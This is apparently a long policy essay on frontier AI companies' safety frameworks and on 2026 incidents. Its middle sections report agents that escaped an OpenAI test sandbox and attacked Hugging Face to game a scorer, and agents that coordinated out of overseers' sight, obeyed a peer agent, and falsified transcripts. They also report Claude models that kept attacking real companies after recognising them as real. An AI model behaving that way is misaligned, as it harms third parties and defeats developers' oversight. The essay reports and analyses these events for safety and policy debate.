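"Withdrew" is more accurate than "broke". Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it announced the change before any model had forced it to choose between pausing and going ahead. The company itself says the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". But the timing also counts against Anthropic. It already had plenty of rivals in 2023, and its promise to pause was valuable only because it might have to keep it at a disadvantage. Because Anthropic withdrew the promise in advance, nobody will find out whether it would have kept it.

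Its argument about consequences is stronger. If the company paused alone, the world would gain at most as much time as the company's lead over its rivals, which was small in early 2026. But the argument leaves out how a pause might have influenced others. If the company best known for caution had stopped and explained why, legislators and rivals would have had to respond.

Anthropic kept some promises that depend on its competitors. In these promises, "highly capable" in practice means a model that crosses the AI research threshold.

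| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong safety argument, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
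| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A rival is close behind and careless | Nothing specific |

Anthropic's own list omits the situation in the last row, which is the one the company expects. In April 2026, the company added that it could also pause in other circumstances. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no commitment applies, but the company could keep that promise by strongly considering a pause and then deciding against it.

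The second row resembles caution in the Stag Hunt, where each company is willing to hold back once it is confident that the other will. But this commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If all the companies adopted the same clause, each could wait for the others to provide this evidence first, and they could all race without breaking a promise.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

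The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. It allowed OpenAI to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version sets two thresholds for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI says it would halt further development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be. As written, this is a firmer promise to stop than any that remains in Anthropic's policy.

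The same version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks in the world had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

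The reasoning is that a second model with weaker filters adds little marginal risk if attackers can already get detailed help from someone else's unguarded model. This may be true for one company at one moment, but it is less reassuring when several companies reason the same way, because each can relax its safeguards a little and point to the others' models. Requiring OpenAI to stay above the rival's standard limits how far its safeguards can fall, but the limit depends on how weak the rival's safeguards are.

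This clause allows OpenAI to take fewer precautions because a rival is careless, whereas under the Charter it was supposed to stand aside for a careful rival. The clause did not immediately cause standards to collapse, however. In July 2025, xAI launched Grok 4 without publishing a safety report. Eight days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as High for biological and chemical risks even though the company had no definitive evidence that the model would help a novice cause severe harm. The clause would have been hard to apply to Grok 4, because nobody outside xAI could tell whether it was a high-risk system by OpenAI's definition.

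Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and sets lower alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches them. When a model reaches a critical level, the company must make a case that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and a governance body must approve that case before general release. Since September 2025, the framework has also called for such a review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, a stage that many release rules don't cover.

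Google DeepMind openly acknowledged the influence of rivals earlier than Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, it recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless every company applied them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. For example, protecting one company's model weights from spies achieves little if the spies can steal an equally good model from another company. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind did not list steps it would take before relaxing its safeguards.

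OpenAI's framework is the clearest of the three about when development would halt, and Anthropic's has the most detail about how the company reaches its judgements. All three now make at least some safeguards depend on what rivals do, which none of them did in 2023.

### The judgements of 2026

Anthropic rewrote the CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026. Until then, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" dangerous groups, such as moderately funded teams with expert backing, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the new wording, the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, which is a harder test of capability, but the harm need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. Anthropic said the change better matched the danger it was worried about.

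Two weeks later Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It judged that the underlying model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That sounds a lot like the capability described in the old threshold. But the old threshold also required a greater catastrophe, so Mythos 5 would not necessarily have crossed it.

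A different verdict would have changed little. Anthropic's plan for its own models above CB-2 is to apply safeguards at least as strong as the existing ones to more kinds of requests, and to tell policymakers about the most worrying threats. It had already extended the safeguards for Mythos 5. The expensive requirement, security good enough to stop most operations by the world's best state hackers, appears only among the recommendations for the industry.

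On 22 September, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5, classifying it as CB-1 but not CB-2. It released the model with the same extended biology safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic also judged Opus 5.5 far from able to replace its researchers, and said that external testing was consistent with this. METR (2026) had ten working days of access and used five tasks. METR drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR said its work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold", so it offers a useful outside opinion on the model's abilities but not an audit of Anthropic's decision.

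Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Teams using it produced research plans that graders thought would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, however, and Anthropic again decided the model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but wanted to know what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. He expects that some model will eventually make a sudden advance, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

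The tests are also slow to run. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work, and found no automated test for CB-2 newer than one introduced in May. Anthropic released three models between September and November. If that pace continues, it will have less time to recruit experts for each model.

Mowshowitz did object to another part of the Mythos 5.2 decision. Anthropic said the model had not crossed the AI research threshold, which is met when AI doubles the pace of progress. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

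Both statements could be right, because Anthropic counts overall progress in capabilities, and some of that comes from buying more chips. In the policy's illustration, computing power triples in a normal year, and so does the capability gained from each unit of it, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If METR's figure applies only to efficiency, and AI doesn't speed up the supply of chips, computing power still triples each year. At 1.9 times the normal speed, efficiency improves by 3 to the power of 1.9, or about eightfold, so the total gain is about 24-fold, roughly 1.45 times the normal pace. At 3 times the normal speed, efficiency improves 27-fold and the total gain is 81-fold. On these assumptions, METR's central estimate leaves Anthropic below its threshold, and the top of the range puts it exactly at the threshold.

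Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In July it specified that steady overall progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that there is no runaway acceleration to worry about if other factors keep cancelling out the speed-up. But a company could then hand most of its research to AI without crossing the threshold, as long as something else was slowing the research down. This threshold also matters more than CB-2, because it determines whether a model is "highly capable", and Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to such models.

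### Safeguards, delays and halts

Anthropic's main threshold decisions since 2025 all ended in a release.

| Date | Model | Judgement | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | Could not rule out dangerous help with weapons | Released it with ASL-3 safeguards |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | ASL-3 still sufficient | Released it with the same safeguards |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | AI research threshold not crossed, but hard to rule out | Released it and reported on sabotage risk |
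| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | CB-1 assumed, CB-2 not crossed | Released Fable to everyone with extended biology safeguards, and Mythos to vetted users |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Same as June | Released them with the extended safeguards |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Same as June | Same as June |

No company has publicly attributed a halted training run to one of these thresholds. OpenAI's halt in 2026 followed its agents' break-ins.

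The best candidate for a delayed release is OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2, which anyone could download and modify. In July 2025, a few days before the planned launch, Altman postponed it, saying OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. The company then trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, judged that even these were below the High threshold, and released the model on 5 August. The framework probably contributed to the delay of a few weeks, but OpenAI had already postponed the model once, and outsiders can't tell how much other work remained.

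Thresholds have mostly led companies to add safeguards, and the safeguards have made releases easier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong protections in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Someone who wants responsible AI at full speed can count this as a success, because the company had a defence ready when a danger appeared in tests, and hundreds of millions of people got a useful product. This example is much less reassuring about dangers that classifiers can't stop, such as misbehaviour by a model that is doing the company's own research.

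A promise that depends on rivals can still bind a company, but only if somebody can tell when the condition holds. OpenAI's clause does reasonably well by this test because OpenAI has to announce when it is using the clause. Anthropic's promises require "clear" or "strong" evidence about models that its competitors may not have announced. Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little about its rivals to be sure, and will then have to rely on its own judgement.

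The law may not enforce Anthropic's promises to delay either. California can penalise a company that ignores the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, but Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses the state's requirements in a separate compliance framework. Anthropic may therefore be the only one who can enforce the promises, and its board can approve a new version of the policy that takes effect the day it is published.

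## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026 and the warnings before it

Companies usually turn off some safeguards when they test a model for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, during such tests at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, was the worst affected.

### From a test to an attack

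The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a flaw in a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with agents working on other tasks. A research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI never planned to release, did most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

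OpenAI's agents had been getting around both restrictions for two months. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note for other agents on a system they shared, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet. By 4 July there was enough of this activity to cause an outage. OpenAI's security team repaired the system, which happened to wipe the messages, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. On 8 July it launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and that evening some of them set up a new message board.

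The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services. Agents then attacked OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI found no effect on its products or its customers' data.

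Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company had called in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI staff connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its own security team had discovered the activity. Reuters' sources said the company didn't know about it until it saw Hugging Face's post, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Both accounts could be partly true, but the alert came three days after the post and eight days after the break-in began.

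### What METR found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks in order to gather information for the group.

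The agents were trying to cheat. Many had been stuck on tasks that turned out to be impossible, which ExploitGym's designers hadn't intended. OpenAI later counted 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon found a shortcut to the flags, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI first said they had gone to Hugging Face for solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how the flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted them and passed without attacking anyone.

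Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. Some refused to join, and one called the attack "clearly infrastructure hacking". Another hesitated, then went ahead when a fellow agent told it to, though that agent had no authority to give permission. METR also found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which is worrying because overseers rely on those transcripts.

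METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR stated that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. It also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced its editing. The bigger limitation was that METR looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI's staff had responded to them. Its report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did and why, but not enough to determine whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

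### The warnings

OpenAI has conceded that it should have acted sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of activity, but the on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. The people who handled the July outage did not understand what the messages meant.

In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller discovered another missed warning sign. On 13 May, OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported. He thinks catching this at the time could have prevented the July attack. OpenAI had disclosed some of the activity in August, and neither company found evidence that it was part of the July attack.

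On 29 September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the report, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Business Standard carried the story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

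OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He added that it had slowed some development work and recognised that it needed to improve faster. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the Times story, gives his response at length.

This is more direct evidence of a trade-off between speed and care than the earlier reports about OpenAI's shortened safety tests, because the reporters saw emails and, by this account, the executives gave the release schedule as their reason. The employees had also identified the right weakness. OpenAI already had a system that checks models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company later calculated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a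 day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The employees are anonymous, and complaining about poor monitoring isn't the same as predicting an attack on another company. But OpenAI could have extended a safeguard it already used elsewhere, rather than inventing a new one, which might have taken months. The extension would have required computing power and perhaps a delay of some days, much shorter than the delay after the attack.

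Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the research model, moved staff to security and safety work, and paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it had delayed its next model, Astra. OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". This slowdown, which came after the harm, is one of the few clear cases since 2019 of an episode slowing the training of a frontier model.

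OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The new rule would have given the staff on call on 27 June a reason to stop a test that they let continue without understanding what they were seeing.

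It is harder to judge OpenAI's decision at the end of July to close the preparedness team, which had assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks, and divide its work among senior staff in other teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* objects that no single team now has a complete view of those risks. Specialists may decide faster about biology or hacking, but the July attack got as far as it did partly because people in different teams each knew only some of the facts.

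OpenAI published far more about the attack than any law required, but it did not find everything its agents had done. It acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI's employees did not realise its agents had attacked RubyGems, a software repository, until the Nightingale Collective, a safety group, discovered the attack.

### Other companies' incidents

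OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. Irregular, an outside testing company, had run exercises in which the instructions told Claude that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July and a fourth in September:

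- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems and gave it access to a security company's infrastructure. It considered early on that this might be the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't.
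- **An internal research model** broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into a third party's system in January 2026. It gained administrator access, changed settings and read personal information, according to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026).

In July, Anthropic considered its three cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to give a model the right goals. Its models had used a connection left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's had broken out. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't excuse Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after recognizing that it shouldn't. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported that by September, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5's recklessness.

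Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service during a test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular said the problem was the same one Anthropic had disclosed, and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment (Security Affairs, *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*). Two days later, a US senator wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking, among other things, how the company authorises tests with reduced safeguards (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

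Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. Willison (2026) reports in *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"* that Google had known since July but said nothing until the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said the hacks had not warranted disclosure because the model did no harm and stopped each time it detected that the company was real.

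### What the counts include

By September several counts of incidents were in circulation, and they measured different things.

| Count | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 incidents | Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests |
| New York Times | More than 10 at OpenAI | Attempted break-ins, including at US government websites, but also concealed mistakes, invented data and files uploaded without permission |
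| AISI | 19 instances in 122 test attempts | Unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet, with no known harm |
| METR | Dozens across all major AI companies | Agents clearly violating the intentions of developers or users |

The AISI figures come from tests the British institute ran in late July, mostly with Mythos 5. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, compared with 19 in 122 in AISI's tests. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, turned off the companies' classifiers and counted unsuccessful attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. Anthropic's first search also missed the fourth case, which it found after widening the search to 481 million transcripts, according to Infosecurity Magazine. METR's count, which The Decoder reported in July, is the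 broadest because it isn't limited to hacking.

Counting incidents also hides their size, since 700 agents attacking Hugging Face and one agent breaking into a single application each count as one incident. The cases aren't independent either, because Irregular's tests produced incidents at Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The count of four companies therefore partly reflects one supplier's mistakes. But most of these incidents came to light only when someone looked for them, so the true numbers are probably higher.

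Commercial pressure can't explain all of this, because AISI, a government body with no product to launch, also gave agents internet access with too little supervision. Testers everywhere seem to have underestimated what their agents would do. Competition made that mistake more serious at OpenAI, where a release schedule gave managers a reason not to look more closely.

### Amodei's forecast and the sceptics

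In September, Amodei argued that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, citing similar but less severe incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic. If companies all train agents by rewarding success and test them with safeguards off, each can learn from the attack without waiting for its own failure, even if some are more careful than others. Google set a bad example by staying silent, whereas Anthropic began a review within two days of OpenAI's disclosure and uncovered break-ins that the two victims it could reach had not noticed.

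Amodei accepts that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over "the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. His concern and the incidents contributed to the calls for a slowdown and the White House accord that followed.

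Some security specialists see less novelty in the attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the agents' speed and autonomy were new, and that the lasting lessons are old ones about isolating untrusted code and protecting credentials. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, is no less alarmed than Amodei but says the "so-called rogue agents" do what they are programmed to do. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, blames management and wants it replaced.

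Sceptics have a stronger argument, based on OpenAI's own data. When the company repeated the test with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The July attack may therefore be a poor guide to how models behave with ordinary safeguards. The agents also got in each other's way and spent days on an attack that could not improve their scores.

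But a hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once. A single agent started the main message board in July, and hundreds of others then did things they might never have tried alone. Familiar methods also become more dangerous at machine speed because defenders have less time to respond. Safeguards help only where someone applies them, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

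Amodei's forecast also assumes that capabilities will keep growing quickly, that alignment won't improve much, and that defenders won't catch up. The first assumption is plausible. The second is less certain now that companies are training against this kind of behaviour, and Anthropic's newest model did stop by itself. The evidence on defenders is mixed, since Hugging Face contained its attackers within days while other victims never noticed theirs. Amodei gives no calculation linking control of 41 servers to control of the internet. His range of 6 to 12 months means about March to September 2027, so nobody can check the forecast yet. The case for treating the incident as a shared failure doesn't depend on his forecast.

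## Calls for a slowdown in 2023 and 2026

Less than eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Outsiders had made a similar request in 2023, and no company paused. In 2026, the request came from people who ran the companies or worked for them. They asked for less than the outsiders had, and they could point to an attack that had already happened.

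### The letter of March 2023

In late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the companies couldn't arrange it quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. Bengio, Russell, Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, and the letter eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

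Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little, and called for a complete shutdown instead. The AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, with two colleagues, objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds and neglected the harm companies were already doing. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two prominent AI scientists, thought a pause would hold back useful research. Altman agreed that the industry needed more caution but said the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause.

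In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. OpenAI may therefore have kept to the letter's terms, though Altman had not agreed to them. Google announced the same month that it was training Gemini, and later reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks. The signatories had wanted to stop this kind of training. In July Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2, which the letter permitted because neither model was stronger than GPT-4. Musk launched xAI the same month.

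The competition-law researcher Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the letter "changed nothing", because no company could be confident that the others would follow. The choice of threshold made this problem worse, because in March 2023 only OpenAI had a model at the level of GPT-4. A pause would have bound OpenAI immediately, while its rivals could have kept training until they caught up. The signatories also proposed no way to check that anyone else had stopped.

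### A request from inside the companies

By June 2026, the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, had written in an essay on recursive self-improvement that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expected Anthropic to do so if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead).

The employees' statement followed in late July. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to "support an international effort" to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, and the total has since risen to 1,386. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

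The employees' request is much smaller than the one in 2023. They named no model, date or length of time, and they asked only for the means to slow down, not for anyone to use them yet. A government could grant the whole request without slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the political setting might explain it. Officials had spent two months restricting individual models under few published rules. After Fable 5, they had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

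One advantage of a modest request was that people from rival companies could all sign it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need a way to coordinate. In a Stag Hunt, several hundred signatures from a rival's staff are some evidence that the rival would hold back too. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing these mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly "can make things worse".

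### Amodei's three steps

In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned of the threat to humanity, which drew Congress's attention. Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order.

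| Step | What would happen | Status on 12 September |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors get continuing, employee-like access to check safety practices, report incidents and examine how a company trains its models | A commitment by Anthropic, and a request that governments require the same of other frontier companies |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress" | A request to rivals, and to governments for legal support |
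| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify them | A request to governments |

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow development. Evaluators can report publicly whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but on 12 September there was no such promise to check.

For the third step, Amodei described several possible agreements, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat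 fast", and that doing so could make AI much safer. He compares the limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

### Nine hours of agreement

Musk was the first rival to respond, quoting the essay on X an hour after it appeared and writing, "Dario is right." At 12:30 pm Eastern time Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis responded at 7 pm and was more guarded, writing that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details "need working through". Berkowitz noted that it was not yet clear whether the companies agreed on what "slow" means.

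Only Altman added specifics, calling embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would admit them too. He also wrote that progress would still be rapid, but slower than it could be, because safety cases and monitoring "have significant costs". OpenAI had already been moving in this direction. Days before the essay, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, had written that the company would support international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

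Musk and Hassabis promised no particular action in their posts. Musk's agreement is especially weak evidence of what he would do, because he had signed the 2023 letter and then started a company that joined the race. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, although Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the employees' statement.

### What changed since January

In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that somebody will follow it, and that if the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He did think the democracies could slow down slightly if export controls on chips held China back enough to give them time.

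In September Amodei wrote that the industry "must slow the pace", and he gave two new reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Neither undermines his January arguments. The recipe is no harder to follow than it was, and the short American lead over China still limits how far the companies can slow down. His reversal is therefore smaller than the two quotations suggest. He changed his mind about how dangerous full speed is, and so about whether to use that lead to slow down.

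The attack mattered more to Altman, who called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He then said the industry might have to pace development so that society had time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". But the attack can't fully explain Anthropic's change of position, because the company made its conditional offer to pause in June, before the attack.

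The companies also had a political reason to support a slowdown. When Berkowitz wrote, the midterm elections were 51 days away, data centres were unpopular, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Even if the executives were sincere, their support might weaken if the political pressure eased.

### What to do with the extra time

Amodei says the question for anyone proposing a pause was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks there was no good answer in 2023. Models couldn't act coherently as agents or do much deceiving or hacking, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He writes that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster, and that the delay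 would also give the public time to debate how to use AI.

The July attack supports his claim about today's models. METR's short investigation revealed behaviour that nobody could have studied in GPT-4, and much of the material remains unexamined. If companies waited longer between models, researchers could examine more of it before the next model made some of it outdated.

He is less convincing about 2023. The six months could have gone into work that doesn't require studying a capable model, such as protecting model weights, writing tests for dangerous capabilities and setting up government testing centres. Anthropic published its first safety framework six months after the letter, and Britain founded its AI Safety Institute two months after that. With a pause, more of this would have been in place before the next generation of models.

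Amodei's comparison with bacteria also raises a problem for his proposal. A more capable model is always a better research subject, so in 2028 somebody could dismiss the models of 2026 in the same way and conclude that slowing down had been premature. His proposal therefore depends on today's models failing in ways that resemble the failures of much stronger ones. The attack makes this plausible for agents that cheat on tests. It is much less clear for systems far more intelligent than people, and Yudkowsky would say that methods that work on weaker models will stop working on those systems.

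Companies would also have to use the extra time for safety. A company that postpones a training run frees thousands of chips, which it could use for alignment research or for serving more customers. OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly never got the chips it had been promised. Amodei recognises that pacing could become "an empty exercise". Evaluators would therefore need to see both whether a company waited and how it used the extra months.

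### Who gains from a slowdown

Late that Saturday night, David Sacks, a former Trump official, responded to the endorsements by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick, as Berkowitz reported. Regulatory capture here means companies getting the government to write rules that suit them and burden their competitors.

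Daring a company to go first is a fair way to test how much it will sacrifice, but it doesn't reliably show whether the company means what it says, since even a sincere company can lose by going first. Anthropic could also partly answer the dare, because it had committed to evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and in November it announced some limits on its own pace.

The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that every step of the plan benefits Anthropic. The company wants the government to require its rivals to do the testing and auditing it already does. Karpf adds that Anthropic is winning the race and isn't worried enough to delay its own share listing.

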